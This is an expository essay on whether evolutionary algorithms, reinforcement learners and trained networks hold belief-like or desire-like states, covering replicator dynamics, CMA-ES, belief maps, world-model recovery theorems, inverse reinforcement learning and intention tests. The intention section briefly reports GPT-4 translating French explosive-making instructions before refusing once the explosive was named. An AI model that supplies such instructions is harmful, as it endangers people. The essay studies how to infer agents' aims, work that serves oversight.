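P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

| Selection | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|
| Share of a type before selection | Prior probability of a hypothesis |
| Fitness of the type | Likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true |
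| Mean fitness | Overall probability of the evidence |
| Share of the type after selection | Posterior probability of the hypothesis |

If two types have shares of 0.5 each and fitnesses of 3 and 1, the mean fitness is 2, so the new shares are 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25. Someone who thought two hypotheses equally probable, and then saw evidence three times as likely under the first as under the second, would arrive at the same numbers. A fitness of 3 can't be a probability, but only the ratio between the fitnesses affects the result. A second round of selection gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1.

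Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed that the replicator equation matches Bayesian updating. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, goes further and argues that anything that performs a Bayesian update is performing Bayesian inference, and that natural selection is therefore inference outside any mind.

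The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that an evolving population infers anything. Suppose someone puts the same amount into two investments, and one triples while the other stays flat. Their shares of her money go from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25 by the same equation, but nobody would say that her portfolio had inferred anything. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, points out that many systems have this form because it describes any proportional growth. He also notes that Shalizi stated the result in reverse, with Bayesian updating following the replicator equation. Harper, too, treats Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation, because a type's fitness can depend on which other types are present, whereas a hypothesis's likelihood doesn't depend on how probable its rivals are. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V*, thinks the analogy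 has so far provided "little more than a match of labels".

A share of 0.75 is a degree of belief only if it is the probability of something. If each candidate is a possible floor plan, and its fitness is the probability it gave to the robot's latest sensor readings, then the shares are the probabilities of the floor plans. Pathiraja and Wacker (2025), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, prove a continuous-time version of this, in which a type's growth rate measures how well it fits the data. But if the candidates are feature settings and fitness is the dirt removed, no hypothesis is being tested. A share of 0.75 for 1100 then means that this setting has done well under selection, not that anything is 75% likely to be true.

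The same arithmetic can also describe a desire-like state. *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations* applies one update rule of this kind to both inference and action. In inference, the shares are probabilities of hypotheses and the input is evidence, while in action they are tendencies to act and the input is a gain in utility. The equation alone therefore cannot show whether a population resembles a belief or an inclination.

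Mutation weakens the match further. Suppose that after each round of selection 10% of each type turns into the other. The fitter type's share after the first round is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 instead of 0.75, and over later rounds it levels off at about 0.86. Without mutation it would approach 1. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, shows that these dynamics still have a Bayesian counterpart, which is the prediction of something that keeps changing. If the tiger in the tiger problem might swap doors between one sound and the next, the agent would face the same kind of prediction. It could never become certain, and old sounds would soon be useless as evidence. Akyıldız concludes that evolution is more like tracking than learning. A real genetic algorithm matches the equation even less closely, because its population is small, so shares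 also drift by chance, and because it often selects by rank, so scores of 3 and 1 have the same effect as scores of 300 and 1.

### Algorithms that store a distribution

Some evolutionary algorithms store probabilities. An estimation-of-distribution algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible solutions, draws candidates from it, scores them, and adjusts the distribution to produce more candidates like the best ones. For each feature, the simplest versions store only the probability that a new candidate will have it.

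The table shows how two of them would use the results above, with 1100 and 1010 again as the two best candidates. UMDA, the univariate marginal distribution algorithm, sets each probability to the proportion of selected candidates that have the feature. PBIL, population-based incremental learning, moves each probability only part of the way towards that proportion, in this example a tenth of the way.

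| Feature | Starting probability | After UMDA | After PBIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side brush | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Extra suction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow driving | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second pass | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |

After one round, based on only four tests, UMDA would include a side brush in every future candidate and never include a second pass. Krejca and Witt describe the usual remedy of keeping every probability slightly away from 0 and 1. PBIL is closer to a believer that revises its opinion, since it combines new results with old.

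PBIL's 0.55 affects which candidates are generated next. If the engineer changed it to 0.05, nearly all the new candidates would lack a side brush. But the number is both a summary of past results and the rule for choosing the next tests, which are separate in Bayesian optimisation. It also doesn't predict how well any candidate will do. If the engineer decided she cared about noise as well as dirt, a surrogate model of cleanliness would still be accurate, and she could combine it with a model of noise. The 0.55 would be useful only insofar as quiet robots needed the same features as robots that clean well.

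Separate probabilities also lose information about combinations. Suppose that slow driving and a second pass each help alone but waste the battery together, and that half of the selected candidates have one and half have the other. UMDA stores 0.5 for each feature, so about a quarter of its next candidates will have both. The selected population retains the information that no candidate combined them. More elaborate versions store such dependencies as a graph. One of them, the "Bayesian optimization algorithm", is an evolutionary algorithm despite its name, not the method described in the previous section.

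Estimation-of-distribution algorithms therefore differ from genetic algorithms in degree. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) observes that one can treat a population as a crude distribution that gives each member an equal chance. A stored model can express much more, and the survey mentions the hope that the model will reveal things about the problem that the best solutions do not. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) cites earlier work that obtained a much more diverse set of good solutions from such a model than population-based algorithms could.

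CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, does the same for quantities that vary continuously, such as brush speed. As *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) sets out, it stores a bell-shaped distribution with three parts:

- the mean, m, which is the centre of the search
- the step size, σ, which sets how far from the centre it looks overall
- the covariance matrix, C, which sets how far it looks in each direction, and which quantities it tends to change together

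Each new candidate is a random draw, x = m + σ × N(0, C), where N(0, C) is a normal distribution centred on zero. The new mean is a weighted average of the best candidates. The algorithm then blends their steps away from the old mean into C, which makes similar steps more likely. If the strongest robots combined faster brushes with more suction, C stretches in that direction. Hansen (2016) writes in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* that the final objective of adapting C is to approximate the contour lines of the fitness function. An adjustable update rate controls how long C retains old information. If each update replaces a tenth of C, about 37% of its information is more than ten generations old.

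*Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) says the mean of this distribution can be interpreted as the current estimate of the optimum, which supports reading it as a belief about where the best setting lies. The spread is harder to read as uncertainty, because the same results can widen it in one algorithm and narrow it in another. Suppose the old mean is a brush speed of 100, the standard deviation is 10, and the algorithm draws 88, 94, 99, 104, 108 and 115. Faster turns out to be better, so it selects 108 and 115, and with equal weights the new mean is 111.5. CMA-ES measures the selected steps from the old mean, which gives a spread of √((8² + 15²) / 2) ≈ 12. A rival algorithm called EMNA measures them from the new mean, which gives 3.5.

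Hansen shows the same effect with 150 random points on a steady slope, of which the best 50 survive. CMA-ES widens its search in the direction of improvement, while EMNA narrows it and risks settling too early. CMA-ES does better because it keeps looking further along the slope, even though EMNA more closely describes where the good points were. This makes the distribution look more like a plan for searching than a report of what the evidence supports. *High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Covariance Matrix Adaptation Strategy* (2024) similarly describes the updates as steps that reduce the function's average value under the distribution, where low values are good. On that account, the distribution is a means to a goal that appears only in the fitness function the engineer wrote.

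### Does selection have aims?

People find it natural to say that selection "wants" fit candidates, or that it gave the polar bear white fur "in order to" hide it. Daniel Dennett defends this way of speaking. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and there is a good reason for it to do so, because it will then get all the food. The chick doesn't know this reason, and nothing else knew it when the behaviour evolved. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". An evolved robot that slows down near stairs would have one too, if its faster relatives had fallen and scored nothing.

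Jerry Fodor thought that selection could not support even this much. With Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini he considered traits that always occur together, such as the heart's pumping of blood and the thumping noise it makes. Every animal with one has the other, so selection must favour both or neither. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out their argument in steps:

1. If there is selection for pumping but not for thumping, then something must be true about what would have happened if the two had come apart.
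2. That can be true only if selection is an agent with a mind, or if there are laws about which traits it favours.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too heavily on context.
5. So there is never selection for one of the two traits and not the other.

Sober rejects both the second and fourth steps. Selection *for* a trait means that the trait causes its bearers to reproduce more, and causes do not need a mind to pick them out. A biologist could muffle the heart and leave it pumping, or stop it pumping and play its sound, and see which animals survived. Dependence on context does not rule out laws either, since the gravitational force on the Earth also depends on everything around it. Sober gives the example of a sex-ratio model in which, under stated conditions, a surplus of males creates selection for producing daughters. He also reports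 that Samir Okasha and others thought the argument threatened all scientific attempts to separate causes from correlations. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini denied this. They accepted that one of the traits causes success, but not that natural selection can distinguish it from the other.

Sober's reply justifies talk of what selection favours, but it doesn't show that selection has desires. Desires are more fine-grained than causes. A bear that didn't know snow was white could want to match the snow without wanting to be white. In the *Letters* of the London Review of Books (2007), Tim Lewens proposed dyeing polar bears green to find out whether whiteness matters or only warmth does. He accepted that this would not separate being white from matching the background, and was content to say that there was selection for both. In the same issue, Simon Blackburn replied that animals whose coats change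 with the seasons show that camouflage is what matters. Both answers are acceptable in biology, and neither requires anything in the process of selection to represent whiteness or camouflage.

Unlike nature, an evolutionary algorithm has a fitness function that somebody wrote for a purpose. We can therefore know what it was meant to reward, but when traits occur together, it can still be unclear what a candidate is responding to. If all the dirt on the test floor lies on dark tiles, a robot that heads for dirt and a robot that heads for dark tiles will score the same, so an engineer who rewarded cleaning may still get a robot that heads for dark tiles. She can find out by scattering dirt on pale tiles, which is an easy way to run Sober's experiment.

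In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes two ways of using goal language. One treats an evolved organism as an agent with a goal, and the other treats "Mother Nature" as an agent who chooses between organisms. He defends the first when the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. He is much more sceptical of the second. Selection doesn't reliably raise average fitness when each candidate's success depends on the others. For example, trees that compete for light grow taller until they all put more energy into their trunks but none gets more light than before.

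By Okasha's standard, talk of goals fits a robot controller better than the algorithm that bred it, especially if all the controller's parts succeed or fail together. The case against attributing an aim to the algorithm is even stronger when it has no fixed target. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe open-ended algorithms that encourage variety and keep whatever meets a minimal criterion, such as surviving long enough to reproduce. They insist that evolution has no goal, and add that evolutionary theory alone is not enough to explain what makes something an agent.

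### What an evolved controller can contain

If the engineer evolves a small neural network to drive the robot, the algorithm stores the network's weights and one score from each test. It never records the network's activity, which changes from moment to moment while the robot is moving.

One unit in the network might multiply its previous activity by 0.9 at every step and add the current dirt reading. Suppose the robot crosses a patch of dirt with a reading of 1, then moves onto clean floor, where the readings are 0. Five steps later, the unit's activity is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the network makes the robot turn back whenever it meets a wall while this activity is above 0.5, a robot that meets a wall at this point will return to dirt it can no longer detect. If it meets the wall after seven steps instead, the activity is 0.48 and the robot won't turn back.

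The unit represents recent dirt and guides the robot's movement, so setting it to zero would stop the robot from turning back. This is a simple belief-like state, and it exists only in the controller. The evolutionary algorithm contains the weight of 0.9 but no information about the dirt in this room today. We therefore can't infer that the controller lacks a state because the algorithm lacks it, and the same is true of Q-learning and the networks it trains. Finding such a unit in a larger evolved network takes the same experiments on internal activity as in any other network.

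Theories differ on whether evolution can give the unit a *function* in the sense that matters for belief. Dretske thought the function had to come from an animal's own learning, and a controller with fixed weights has learnt nothing in its lifetime. Similarly, such a controller passes Butlin's test for agency only if selection across generations counts as learning. Many evolved candidates also have no inner states that could be beliefs. For example, the string 1100 has no memory, and a controller that only turns left when it touches a wall doesn't need beliefs any more than Sterelny's cockroach does.

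### Explaining an evolutionary search

Researchers have started to build explanations for these algorithms, mostly for engineers rather than the people who use the results. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Bacardit, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024), a short review of the early years, dates the field's first dedicated workshop to 2022. A longer roadmap by Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) covers explanations of an algorithm's behaviour, results and configuration, and of the problem it is solving.

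Much of this work describes the path of the search. *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (2024) reports two examples. The first is search trajectory networks, which draw the route an algorithm takes through the possible solutions. In the second, researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data, to the solutions an evolutionary algorithm had explored, to identify the features that prevailed in each generation. For the cleaning robot, such an analysis might show that the side brush spread through the population early and slow driving only later. This would help an engineer see which features the search had settled on, but a feature can also spread because it happened to accompany a useful one.

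Iacovacci's work on biological evolution suggests how to separate the two. He treats each mutation as an experiment in which the parent is the control. If 1100 scores 0.70 and a mutation turns it into 1110, which scores 0.80, then slow driving added 0.10 for that parent. He also proves that, with fixed fitnesses, the change in mean fitness from one generation to the next splits exactly into a part due to selection and a part due to mutation. In the example with two types and 10% mutation, the mean rises from 2 to 2.4, with selection contributing +0.5 and mutation −0.1. His theory covers populations without sexual reproduction, so it would need to be extended to cover crossover, which changes many features at once.

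An engineer could apply this to a simple evolutionary algorithm by logging every candidate's parent, mutation and score. The program could then answer the question "why does this robot drive slowly?" with "because slow driving raised its ancestor's score from 0.70 to 0.80". If the program read this answer from the log, the answer would correctly explain where the feature came from, but it would not be a disposition explanation of anything the robot did this morning. For that, the owner would have to ask about the controller's current state, such as the fading trace of dirt that made the robot turn back.

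## What a value table or a policy reveals

An engineer who wants to know what a robot expected or wanted may have only its stored values or a record of its behaviour to go on, and neither may be enough. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward is the amount of dirt it collects, and its estimate for going through a certain door is 5. The room behind the door may have held exactly 5 units of dirt on every visit, or 10 units on half the visits and none on the rest. The average is 5 either way, so the engineer can't tell from the stored number whether the robot has learnt to expect a certain 5 or an even chance of 10. Infinitely many other mixtures of 0, 5 and 10 units also average 5.

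### Recovering the expected outcome

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved a theorem about this kind of ambiguity in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. It states that in any problem with more than one optimal policy, no one can extract an explanation of the outcome an agent is trying to bring about if the agent has already finished ordinary training. The proof uses a small decision problem in which the agent makes two moves, each either up or down, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

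| Position | Reward for going up | Reward for going down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, leads to the upper room | 0, leads to the lower room |
| Upper room | 2 | 1 |
| Lower room | 1 | 2 |

The agent can collect a total reward of 2 by going up twice or by going down twice. The starting position therefore has a value of 2 whichever route the agent has settled on, so that value doesn't show which route it expects to take.

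The proof depends on a tie. If going up twice earned 2.1, the starting position would have a value of 2.1, and an observer who knew the rewards could tell which route the agent expected to follow. But a value can be ambiguous without a tie. Even if the robot at the door has a single best action, its value of 5 doesn't show what the robot expects to find.

In the proof, the observer also sees only a single number. With the whole table and a plan of the rooms, she could predict everything except the first move, which depends on how the program breaks ties. Once the agent has gone up, she can look up its values in the upper room, which are 2 and 1, and conclude that it will go up again and collect 2. So the example shows that a value alone doesn't reveal the expected outcome, but it leaves open whether an observer who also knows how the environment works could find it.

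Yau and colleagues argue that running an agent forward in a simulator shows what it will do, which can differ from what it learnt to expect. They trained one agent to play blackjack well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The second agent overestimated its risk of going bust and so stopped taking cards too early. A simulation would reproduce the early stopping but not the mistaken estimate that caused it, and an explanation of the agent's motives needs that estimate.

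### A map of expected states

Their remedy is to record the missing information during training. Alongside each value Q(s, a), the program keeps a "belief map", H(s, a), which estimates how often the agent will go on to visit each state and take each action there. Whenever the program updates a value, it also updates the corresponding map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [ 1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

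Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the highest-valued action in the next state, s′. The rule has the same form as the Q-learning update but counts visits instead of rewards.

In the two-square corridor, the only reward is 1, for moving forward from the near square into the kitchen. With the same learning rate of 0.5 and discount factor of 0.9 as before, the map for moving forward from the far square develops as follows.

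| Trip | Map entry for moving forward from the far square | Map entry for moving forward from the near square | Map × rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.75 × 0 + 0.225 × 1 = 0.225 |
| After many trips | Close to 1 | Close to 0.9 | Close to 0.9 |

The last column matches the values that Q-learning gave for the same trips. This is no accident. If one multiplies every entry in the map by the reward for that state and action and adds up the results, the total is the Q-value:

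Σ H(s, a) × R = Q(s, a)

Yau and colleagues prove that this identity holds throughout training if both tables start at zero. Both sides are then equal at the start, and each update preserves the equality because it mixes old and new entries in the same proportions on both sides.

The map also resolves the ambiguity at the door. Ignoring the discount, a robot that always found 5 units would have a map entry of 1 for a room with 5 units. A robot that found 10 units half the time would have entries of about 0.5 each for a room with 10 units and an empty one. Both maps give a value of 5, but a reader can tell the robots apart from the entries.

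In a simulated taxi problem, the researchers subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one to see what the agent expected to change if it chose differently. In one case the two maps showed different routes that were equally good, an example of the tie in their theorem. As the taxi neared its goal, the overlapping routes in its map narrowed to a single shortest path.

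The method needs much more storage than a Q-table alone. The taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, so its Q-table holds 3,000 numbers, but a full map for each of them would take 9 million. For larger problems a neural network can estimate the map, but networks start from random weights, so the identity fails at the first step and the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues still found the approximate maps informative, but they warn that such a map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

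The name "belief map" can also mislead, because the map fails the control condition for a belief-like state. It accurately records the expectations that shaped the agent's Q-values, but the program never uses it to choose an action, and adding it does not change what the agent learns. If an engineer overwrote one of the trained robot's Q-values by hand, the robot might turn left instead of right, but the map would stay the same.

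### Reading a world model from choices

A policy gives only the chosen action, without the numbers in a value table. Even so, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent is enough to work out what its actions lead to, within a known margin of error. The agent must be able to pursue many different goals on request. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. A goal may also offer alternatives, and the agent need achieve only one of them.

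The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the kitchen door has a sticky latch, and a push opens it with probability p. An observer who doesn't know p gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can beep, then push the door 25 times and have it open at most k times, or it can flash a light, then push the door 25 times and have it open more than k times. The robot can't influence the latch, so it can only choose the likelier alternative. A robot that knows the door is fairly reliable will flash its light if k is 3 and beep if k is 22.

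The observer can learn how the latch behaves without touching the door or looking inside the robot. She raises k step by step and notes where the robot switches from flashing to beeping. A perfect robot switches at the median number of openings. If p is 0.5, it switches at 12 or 13, because the two alternatives are exactly equal at 12. Dividing by 25 gives her an estimate for p of 0.48 or 0.52.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate, δ. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 80% of the highest possible probability. The error in the recovered probability is then at most:

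√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push takes two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result, and the initial beep or flash adds one more. Twenty-five pushes therefore make a goal of depth 51. With p = 0.5 and no failures, the error is at most √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.1. With a failure rate of 0.5 it is at most 0.14, and for a perfect agent at depth 201 it is at most 0.05. Rare events are harder to recover. If the latch opened on only 1% of pushes, the bound at depth 51 would be about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even a perfect agent need not have learnt much about it.

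The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or built. It applies to a controller produced by an evolutionary algorithm as well as one trained by reinforcement learning, as long as the controller can handle the goals. A Q-learning robot with one table for one reward can't, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of about depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents that had learnt from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those that had learnt from 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply. These agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover such a model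 from choices alone. The claim that agents built without a model acquire one rests on the proof, not on this experiment.

### Short-sighted agents

The result doesn't hold for an agent that optimises only for the next step. Suppose the robot can open a door by pressing one of two buttons, and it never presses the one less likely to work. If it presses the left button, the observer learns only that the left is at least as likely to work as the right. The chances could be 90% and 10%, 2% and 1%, or equal.

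Richens and colleagues prove this for all agents that are optimal at reaching goals in a single step. Any choices such an agent makes would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects. So we can't use the policy to put any limit on a probability, except that it lies between 0 and 1. The bets about 25 pushes avoid this problem because the agent has to compare totals over many tries, which depend on the size of the probability.

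### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem requires an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see exactly what state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements.

An agent that sometimes chooses at random can hide what it has learnt. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could toss a coin between the two alternatives in every bet and reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and the observer looks for the point at which beeping becomes more probable than flashing. The guarantee is weaker than before. For the latch with p = 0.5 and 25 pushes, the maximum error for an agent without failures rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

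The extension to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals used in the proof have no time limit. After the opening beep or flash, a blind robot can wander at random and will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times. Only the opening choice requires any knowledge. The robot could even achieve the goal without being able to tell that it had.

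This works only because the goals refer to the true state of the door. If they referred to what the robot observes, and everything looked the same to it, the robot could be optimal while knowing nothing about doors. Cifuentes acknowledges this and leaves open how much an observer could recover in such cases. An owner who judges her robot by whether the floor is clean sets a goal about the floor's true state. If the robot's goal is instead a clean reading on its own dirt sensor, its success is weaker evidence of what it knows about the floor.

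### Knowledge in pieces

Few agents do equally well at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent without memory will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which sets a maximum depth and whose proof needs success on only a small set of goals. But it makes a single failure rate a poor summary of what an agent knows.

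Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. A robot with an accurate model of the kitchen door would pass the test for the door even if its model of the garage ramp were very poor. For a transition that passes, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n when failures are rare. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check the robot's model of the door but can't certify that model for an observer who doesn't already know the probability.

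These theorems are also limited as a way to explain behaviour, because they assume competence and so recover the real environment, up to an error. Explaining why the robot acted requires knowing what it took the environment to be like, including where it was wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover this too, if one assumes that the agent acts almost optimally by the standards of its own model. That is a substantial assumption, because it presupposes that the agent has a model.

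### Watching without asking

In all these procedures the observer chooses the goals. She learns much less if she only watches an agent pursue one goal in one environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and the AI has learnt exactly how well each treatment works in its usual patients. Bellot and colleagues then consider patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level, and construct two models the AI might have.

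| Success rate | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe in the usual patients, including how often treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. An AI with either model would give those patients treatment B. But the two AIs would treat the new patients differently, and nobody could have predicted from their past behaviour which treatment each would choose.

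The behaviour does narrow the possibilities. Without any data, treatment B's advantage in the new patients could lie anywhere between −100 and +100 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues show that the data restrict it to between −40 and +80. In other cases such limits are tight enough to rule out a decision, which could be all that a safety inspector needs. Explaining the AI's choice also requires knowing which of the two models it was using.

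### Many aims fit one policy

The theorems so far concern what an agent expects. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses what it wants. It takes an agent's policy and a description of its environment and looks for the reward function that the agent is maximising. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons why the answer is not unique:

- If every action earns the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so this trivial reward fits any policy.
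- Multiplying all the rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged.
- Two quite different rewards can happen to recommend the same behaviour in a given environment.

The third reason matters most for explanation. The corridor robot's habit of moving forward fits a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1 for every step spent in the corridor equally well, because entering the kitchen ends the trip. The habit therefore doesn't show whether the robot is after the kitchen or trying to get out of the corridor. To find out, the engineer could open a bathroom door right beside the starting square. If entering the bathroom also ends the trip, a robot that is avoiding the corridor should now leave that way, while one that is after the kitchen should still head there.

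Results in the field support this approach. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged, and notes that combining behaviour from several tasks can remove some of the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a unique answer is often unnecessary. To build a second robot that behaves well in the same corridor, any reward with the same optimal policies will do. Explaining the first robot's behaviour requires a more specific answer. It doesn't matter to the owner whether the reward is 10 or 1, but "it wanted to reach the kitchen" and "it wanted to leave the corridor" are different answers to her question.

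### Testing an intention by guaranteeing the outcome

Opening the bathroom door tests what an agent wants by changing its circumstances. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using the same idea. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

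The definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have lit the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Some actions have several motives, as when someone gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax. Under the full definition, the intended outcomes are then the smallest set that would make the alternative just as good if they were going to happen anyway.

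This version refers to the agent's own beliefs and preferences, which an observer can't see, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version in which the observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a graded alternative, an "intention quotient" to help establish responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

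The test suits the robot that took the long way round a room because of a vase. Suppose someone replaces the vase with a rubber one and the robot learns that it can't break. If the robot intended to keep the vase intact, it should switch to the direct route. The test also gives a clear result for habits. If someone cleans the kitchen before the corridor robot sets out, the robot still goes there because its table has values only for squares, so by this test it did not intend a clean kitchen.

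Ward and colleagues apply the test to two agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. One agent had trained with the coin always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The other agent had trained with coins in many places, and it changed course when the coin moved. Both had received their reward for getting the coin, which confirms that one can't infer a trained agent's aim from its reward.

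The behavioural test is permissive, as the paper acknowledges, because it can ascribe intentions to almost anything that adapts. Applied loosely, it implies that a thermostat intends to warm the room, since the thermostat leaves the boiler off if another heater does the job. The test can also confuse beliefs with aims. In one demonstration, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. On a literal reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But naming the explosive may have changed what the model took the text to be, or how much weight it gave to being harmless over being helpful. Either explanation fits the change in behaviour, and the paper doesn't claim to settle which is right.

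### How the results fit together

Two results on whether an observer can recover an agent's expectations seem to conflict because they start from different evidence. Yau and colleagues conclude that the expectations can't be recovered from a single value, which sums up the agent's prospects under one reward. Richens and colleagues conclude that they can be recovered from the agent's choices under a long series of goals, since each choice rules out some of the possibilities that the previous ones left open. If the robot that gives the door a value of 5 could take on such goals, an observer could offer it bets on how often the room holds 10 units. Its choices would show whether it expects a sure 5 or an even chance of 10.

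The results also differ in what the observer must already know. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which any two help to determine the third. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the environment and the policy, and their own procedure derives the environment from the goal and the policy. In the last two cases, the observer needs to see how behaviour changes across environments or goals, because one policy for one situation is not enough. If she knows neither what the agent wants nor what it expects, she has to infer both from its behaviour alone, which is the problem in the example of GPT-4 and the explosive.

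None of this gives the robot access to its own expectations. In the procedure with the latch, the observer thinks of the bets, writes down the answers, finds the switching point and divides by 25. The robot only beeps or flashes. Its program need not store its answers, compare them or draw any conclusion from them, including that it treats the latch as opening half the time. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that the theorem supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. An engineer could write a program that put the same bets to the robot's policy and fed the results back to the robot, but the robot's access to its expectations would then come from the added program rather than from its competence.

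The theorem therefore bears on whether a belief-like state exists, though it doesn't settle that question either. A neural network computes its policy from its activations, so any information an observer can extract from the policy must also be present somewhere in the network. But that information might be spread across the whole computation, with no single state that an engineer could change to make the robot treat the latch as broken.

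## What has been found inside trained networks

A network's activations are the numbers its units pass to one another while it runs. A large network has a great many of them, and they are unlabelled. Researchers use two methods to find out what activations represent and what they do.

### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the cleaning robot's network represents the kitchen as dirty. She records the activations on many mornings and notes each time whether the kitchen really was dirty. She then looks for a weight for each unit, so that the weighted sum is above 0 on dirty mornings and below 0 on clean ones. With only two units, she might arrive at this:

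score = 3 × first unit − 1 × second unit

If the activations on a new morning are 0.2 and 0.9, the score is −0.3, so the probe outputs "clean". The probe succeeds if it is usually right about mornings that she didn't use to choose the weights.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that keeping the probe simple avoids trivial results. A powerful probe could compute the answer itself from any activations that preserved the camera picture, so we would learn little about the robot from its success.

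Even a simple probe shows only that information is present. It might read the colour of the kitchen walls perfectly, although nothing the robot does depends on that colour. To find out whether the network uses the information, the engineer has to change the activations and check whether the robot's behaviour changes as predicted. She could add 0.3 to the first unit and subtract 0.1 from the second, which is a small step in the direction of the probe's weights. The probe's score rises to 0.7, or "dirty". If the robot now sets off for a kitchen that is actually clean, its network uses something that the probe reads.

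Interventions can mislead too, because almost any large disturbance will change what a network does. Careful studies therefore compare the intervention with an equally large change in a random direction. They also compare the probe with one given only the raw input, in case the probe is computing the information itself rather than reading it from the network.

### A plan in a box-pushing game

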